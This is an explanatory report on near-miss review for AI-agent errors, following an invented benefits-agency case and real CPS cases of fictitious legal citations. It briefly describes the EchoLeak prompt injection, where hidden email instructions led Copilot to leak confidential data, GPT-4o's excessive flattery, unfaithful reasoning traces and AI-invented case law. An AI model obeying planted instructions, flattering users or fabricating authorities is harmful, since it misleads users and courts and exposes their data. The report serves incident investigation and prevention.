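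ARMS separates single events from "safety issues", which are problems that may affect many flights. Assessing an issue also requires estimating how often the triggering problem occurs, which the agency can't do from one letter.

### Search past decisions for the same fault

A score of 500 justifies an immediate search. The agency should also hold back every refusal based on an annual pay statement, because it can do that before it knows the cause.

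The reviewer begins with a simple query for cases where the agent's monthly figure is within 5% of the applicant's annual income in the tax data. It finds the original case and 304 others. The reviewer then checks the query against 12 refusals that appeal panels had already reversed because of this error, and that staff had logged as data corrections. The query found 11 of them. If it finds the same share of all affected cases, there should be about 305 × 12 ÷ 11 = 333 in total.

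The missing applicant had no tax record, so the query had nothing to match. A second query searches the uploaded statements for the word "annual" and finds another 35 cases. Staff read and sort all 340 files.

| What happened to the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| A caseworker noticed the error and corrected it | 212 |
| The clerk kept back the letter | 1 |
| The agency had not yet decided the claim | 86 |
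| The agency refused the claim | 41 |
| Total | 340 |

The near miss was therefore part of an incident that had already harmed 41 people. Only 12 of them had appealed, so a search of appeals alone would have missed the other 29. The agency should reopen those 29 claims without waiting for an application, pay what it owes, and write to all 41 explaining what happened.

The search also shows that the caseworkers' review stopped 212 of the 254 affected refusals that reached it, or about 83%, and missed 42. One of those 42 was then stopped by luck. None of the caseworkers reported the errors they corrected, although a report of any one of them could have started this near-miss review months earlier.

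In five months, the fault produced more hazardous cases than the 200 the agency had expected in a year. The agency's estimate had included applicants' mistakes but not the agent's. With many people affected and no effective control left once a case had passed the caseworkers, the reviewer raises the score to 2,500.

### Find the causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a method for investigating incidents involving AI agents, and the method also works for near misses. They group possible causes into three types and identify the data needed to test each one.

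| Type of cause | What it includes | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", or code that prepares the model's inputs and passes on its outputs | Design documents, change logs, and logs from the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a tool that fails or has too much access, and missing, misleading or malicious information | The user's request, the documents and web pages that the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
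| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out | The model's written reasoning, answers and actions |

Timestamps and the model's reasoning, answers and actions can also help investigators understand the other two types. To rerun the event, investigators also need the exact version and settings, and sometimes access to the model itself.

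Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe a visible flaw in what the agent did, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Anthropic had to revise its first account of its test break-ins partly because it had relied too much on such written reasoning.

At the agency, the reviewer finds in the scaffolding log that the code cropped each page to the table of figures to save computing costs. This cut off the heading "Annual statement", so the model never received the word "Annual", although the natural first guess is that the agent misunderstood the pay statement. When the reviewer reruns 60 statements with the headings restored, the agent converts 58 correctly. The cropping was the main cause, but restoring the headings will not be enough, because two errors remain.

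Without the right data, an investigator may be unable to choose between explanations that call for different fixes. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information leaves open that Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or that it identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Logs and reasoning traces could help settle the question, but outsiders don't have them, so they can't fully judge the fix Microsoft made after researchers reported the weakness.

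### Criticisms of root-cause analysis

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis for decades. A team works backwards from an event, asking why each thing happened until it reaches causes that the hospital can change. In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (2017), Peerally, Carr and colleagues describe eight weaknesses in how health services use the method. The name leads people to look for one root cause, although most events have several. Many investigations are done poorly, and the organisation's interests can shape their findings. Teams usually study one event at one hospital, so they miss patterns, and they often don't learn whether their recommendations worked.

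Looking for a single cause would mislead the benefits agency. If it stopped at the cropped heading, it would not fix the comparison, which cannot distinguish a month from a year. Problems in AI models can also have several causes. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

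Van der Schaaf's database partly addresses this criticism. A single review would not justify checking every place where one system passes figures to another, but if the agency classifies the causes of 50 near misses and finds that 15 involve mismatched units or dates, it has a reason to do so.

### Fix the fault and test the fix

Reviews often produce weak remedies. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) looked at 302 root-cause analyses from one American academic medical centre. Training was the most common remedy, at 20%, and reinforcing existing policy made up another 15%. Some kinds of event kept happening despite repeated analyses. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) looked at 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in Victoria, Australia, and rated only 8% as strong and 48% as weak.

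These ratings follow a hierarchy that safety specialists use to rank remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to do something. A reminder is weak, a checklist is stronger, and a design that makes the error impossible is strongest. A strong rating does not prove that a remedy works, but some remedies rated strong have good evidence behind them. Poon and colleagues (2010) found that nurses in an American hospital made 41% fewer errors in giving drugs, not counting timing errors, on units where they scanned bar codes on the drug and the patient's wristband.

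For the benefits agency, the weak remedy is an email reminding caseworkers to check whether an income is annual. They already catch 83% of these errors, and the email would not change the green mark that misled them in the rest. A stronger remedy is to add a separate field for the pay period and prevent the software from calculating until someone fills it in. The software should also convert both figures to annual amounts before comparing them.

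The agency then tests the change with seeded cases in a copy of the system. The first version looks for the period in the page heading and stops the error in 52 of 60 fictitious annual statements. In the other eight, the period appears only in a footnote. The agency changes the software to ask the applicant whenever it can't find the period, and tests it on 60 new statements. Reusing the old ones would mostly show that the programmers had fixed the eight failures they knew about.

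The second version stops the error in all 60. It also delays 2 of 60 correct monthly payslips, which seems acceptable. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to about 5% of such errors. If affected statements keep arriving at the old rate of 340 in five months, or about 816 a year, as many as 40 a year could get past it. The caseworkers would miss about 7 of these if they performed as before, although the repaired comparison should catch some first.

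### Close the review and share it

A review isn't finished when somebody writes the recommendations. Phimister and colleagues call their last stage "resolution", in which the site checks that people have completed every action. The benefits agency should name one person who can close the review, and only when:

- all 41 applicants have received their money and an explanation
- staff have decided the 86 open claims using the right incomes
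- the fix has passed its test and is running in the live system
- a repeat of both queries three months later has found no new refusals caused by the fault

Finding nothing in the repeat search would be strong evidence that the rate has fallen. At the old rate, three months would have produced about 204 affected cases, and the agency knows its queries can find them. It should run the queries on the agent's original output, because a later correction would hide the error.

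The incident record should have one entry for the fault, with 41 people harmed, linked to the clerk's report. Other agencies may use the same document reader, so the reviewer should send them and the supplier a short description of the fault and the two queries. The queries let an agency check for the fault in an afternoon, whereas an agency that receives only a warning may conclude that its own staff would have noticed.

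### Workload and independence

Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost estimated in 2008 that a root-cause analysis in a hospital takes 20 to 90 hours of staff time. At that rate, full reviews of all the roughly 112 hazardous cases behind a year's flags would take the agency about 2,200 to 10,100 hours, or the work of up to six full-time staff. A two-person team that tried this would build up a backlog, and a serious case might wait behind dozens of trivial ones while logs expired.

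The agency should therefore fully review only the highest-scoring events, such as those at 500 or more. For the rest, a reviewer can take 20 minutes to record what failed, what stopped the error and the probable cause, and study these records together for patterns every few months. Even low-scoring events need a quick query for similar cases, because this review began with one letter and found 41 refusals. Queries are quick once the logs are in order, and the approval records that Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping can save hours of interviews.

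The reviewer should not be somebody whose work is under review. The manager who approved annual statements in March would find it convenient to blame the caseworker, and the caseworker to blame the software. *RCA²*, guidance that the US National Patient Safety Foundation published in 2015, advises review teams to interview the people involved in an event but not to include them as members. The supplier also has an interest in the findings. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers know their systems best but have little incentive to share some of what they find.

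An internal auditor could reasonably lead the review. Before the review closes, the clerk, the caseworker and someone from outside the agency should check its account of what happened, because even sincere internal reviewers can get basic facts wrong.

### Invented authorities at the Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) case shows how that can happen. Sweeting (2026) gives the High Court's account in a postscript to the 8 July judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*. Two people were appealing against extradition to Romania, and the CPS was acting for the Romanian courts. On 3 June 2025, the CPS prepared a document citing earlier decisions to show that judges still followed a 2008 ruling on how to count prison sentences. Two of those decisions, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, were invented.

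| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | The CPS cites the two invented cases |
| 12 June 2025 | A junior barrister's document repeats them |
| 18 September 2025 | A judge gives permission for the appeals, and nobody notices the error |
| 2 February 2026 | The barristers' main written argument omits the cases without saying why |
| 3 February 2026 | The appellants' lawyers tell the CPS that they can't find the cases |
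| 10 February 2026 | The court hears the appeals |
| 3 March 2026 | The CPS sends the court its explanation |
| 9 June 2026 | The CPS corrects its explanation |

The error lasted eight months. About a week before the hearing, two sets of lawyers discovered it separately by trying to look the cases up. A junior barrister on the CPS's side could not find them and told the CPS, and the appellants' lawyers raised the same problem shortly afterwards.

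This was a better safeguard than a clerk knowing an applicant. Opposing lawyers have a professional reason to check each other's citations, and the courts rely on them to do so. But the discovery came late, after the CPS lawyer who reviewed the first document had failed to check it properly. The remaining controls seem to fit "limited" or "minimal" on the ARMS scale.

In its letter of 3 March, the CPS wrongly told the court that its barristers had not noticed the error until the appellants raised it. This misstatement was discovered only after the judge had circulated a draft judgment that repeated it. One of the first facts a near-miss review should establish is who stopped the error, and the CPS had misidentified one of those people. The misstatement mattered to the barristers' reputations, and it also hid that a check on the CPS's own side had eventually worked.

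The review of the same lawyer's 78 other cases found no similar problems. The CPS also reminded its extradition lawyers of their duties, reviewed its processes and circulated the lessons more widely. It concluded that the risk of recurrence was low. A spokesperson said one aim of the review was "to check no other cases were affected" (Legal Cheek, *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court*, 2026).

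The search could not establish that. If the 78 cases were a random sample of the lawyer's work and managers would have spotted every invented citation, finding none rules out only a rate above about 4% of that lawyer's cases, by the rule of three. A search for invented citations, rather than a review of one lawyer's cases, would have covered the lawyer's whole unit. Software could extract every citation from the unit's submissions since its lawyers gained access to generative AI and look each one up. People would then check only the citations it couldn't find.

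The reminder was also a weak remedy, because lawyers had already received a prominent one. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the High Court warned that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else did the research. The ruling came on 6 June 2025, after the CPS's document, dated three days earlier, but before the junior barrister's, dated six days later.

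On 21 April 2026, seven weeks after the CPS's letter to the court, a prosecutor in a second case decided to continue prosecuting a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that her written reasons referred three times to a case that does not exist. A senior colleague confirmed the decision to prosecute six days later, and the boy's lawyers found the error after the CPS disclosed the document in October. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) reports that the court called the matter "unsatisfactory" but found that it did not affect the outcome.

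The source of this second error is less certain. The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real case. Bot Mutiny notes that the judgment doesn't mention AI, and that the claim of an AI-generated search summary comes from the *Guardian*. The CPS attributed the error to legal research on the internet. One recurrence can't establish how common such errors are in a large organisation. But this prosecutor was working on a criminal charge, not an extradition, so the error shows that the first review was too narrow to support its reassuring conclusion.

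The first error had no effect on the appeals. It entered the public record partly because the judge, Sweeting, thought it necessary to describe an error that might have had serious consequences in other circumstances. Its entry in the AI Incident Database is based on a single news report and dated 3 June 2025, the date of the first document.

### Does near-miss review reduce harm?

The evidence that near-miss review reduces harm is limited, and most of it concerns hospitals. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change how they worked, but little evidence that patients did better as a result. Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about root-cause analysis. Only 2 of the 21 studies they reviewed could show to any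 extent that it had made patients safer.

Industry has more encouraging examples. Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke (1999) described how injury rates fell at the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro as employees reported more near misses. But reporting may not explain the fall, because a company that encourages it usually makes other safety improvements at the same time, and injury rates were falling in many industries anyway. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's airline study is better evidence because it compared many companies over time, though it found a benefit only after near misses with an obvious danger.

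These results don't prove that review is useless. Serious harm is rare, so a hospital would need years of data to detect a modest improvement, and better reporting can make recorded harm rise while actual harm falls. Many of the reviews also ended in weak remedies. A study that averages these with reviews that led to a redesign will tend to find a small effect, even if the redesigns worked well.

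A controlled comparison would be easier for software. An agency with ten offices could introduce its next fix in five chosen at random and run the same seeded cases in all ten for a month before extending the fix to the rest. If the fault were already harming people, the agency would have to hold back the affected refusals in all ten offices during that month.

The look-back search is easier to justify because an agency can directly count the people helped. In the invented case, the review found 29 people who had lost their benefits and never appealed, and it stopped wrongful refusals among the 86 claims still waiting. Those people would gain even if no later statistics showed a fall in harm.
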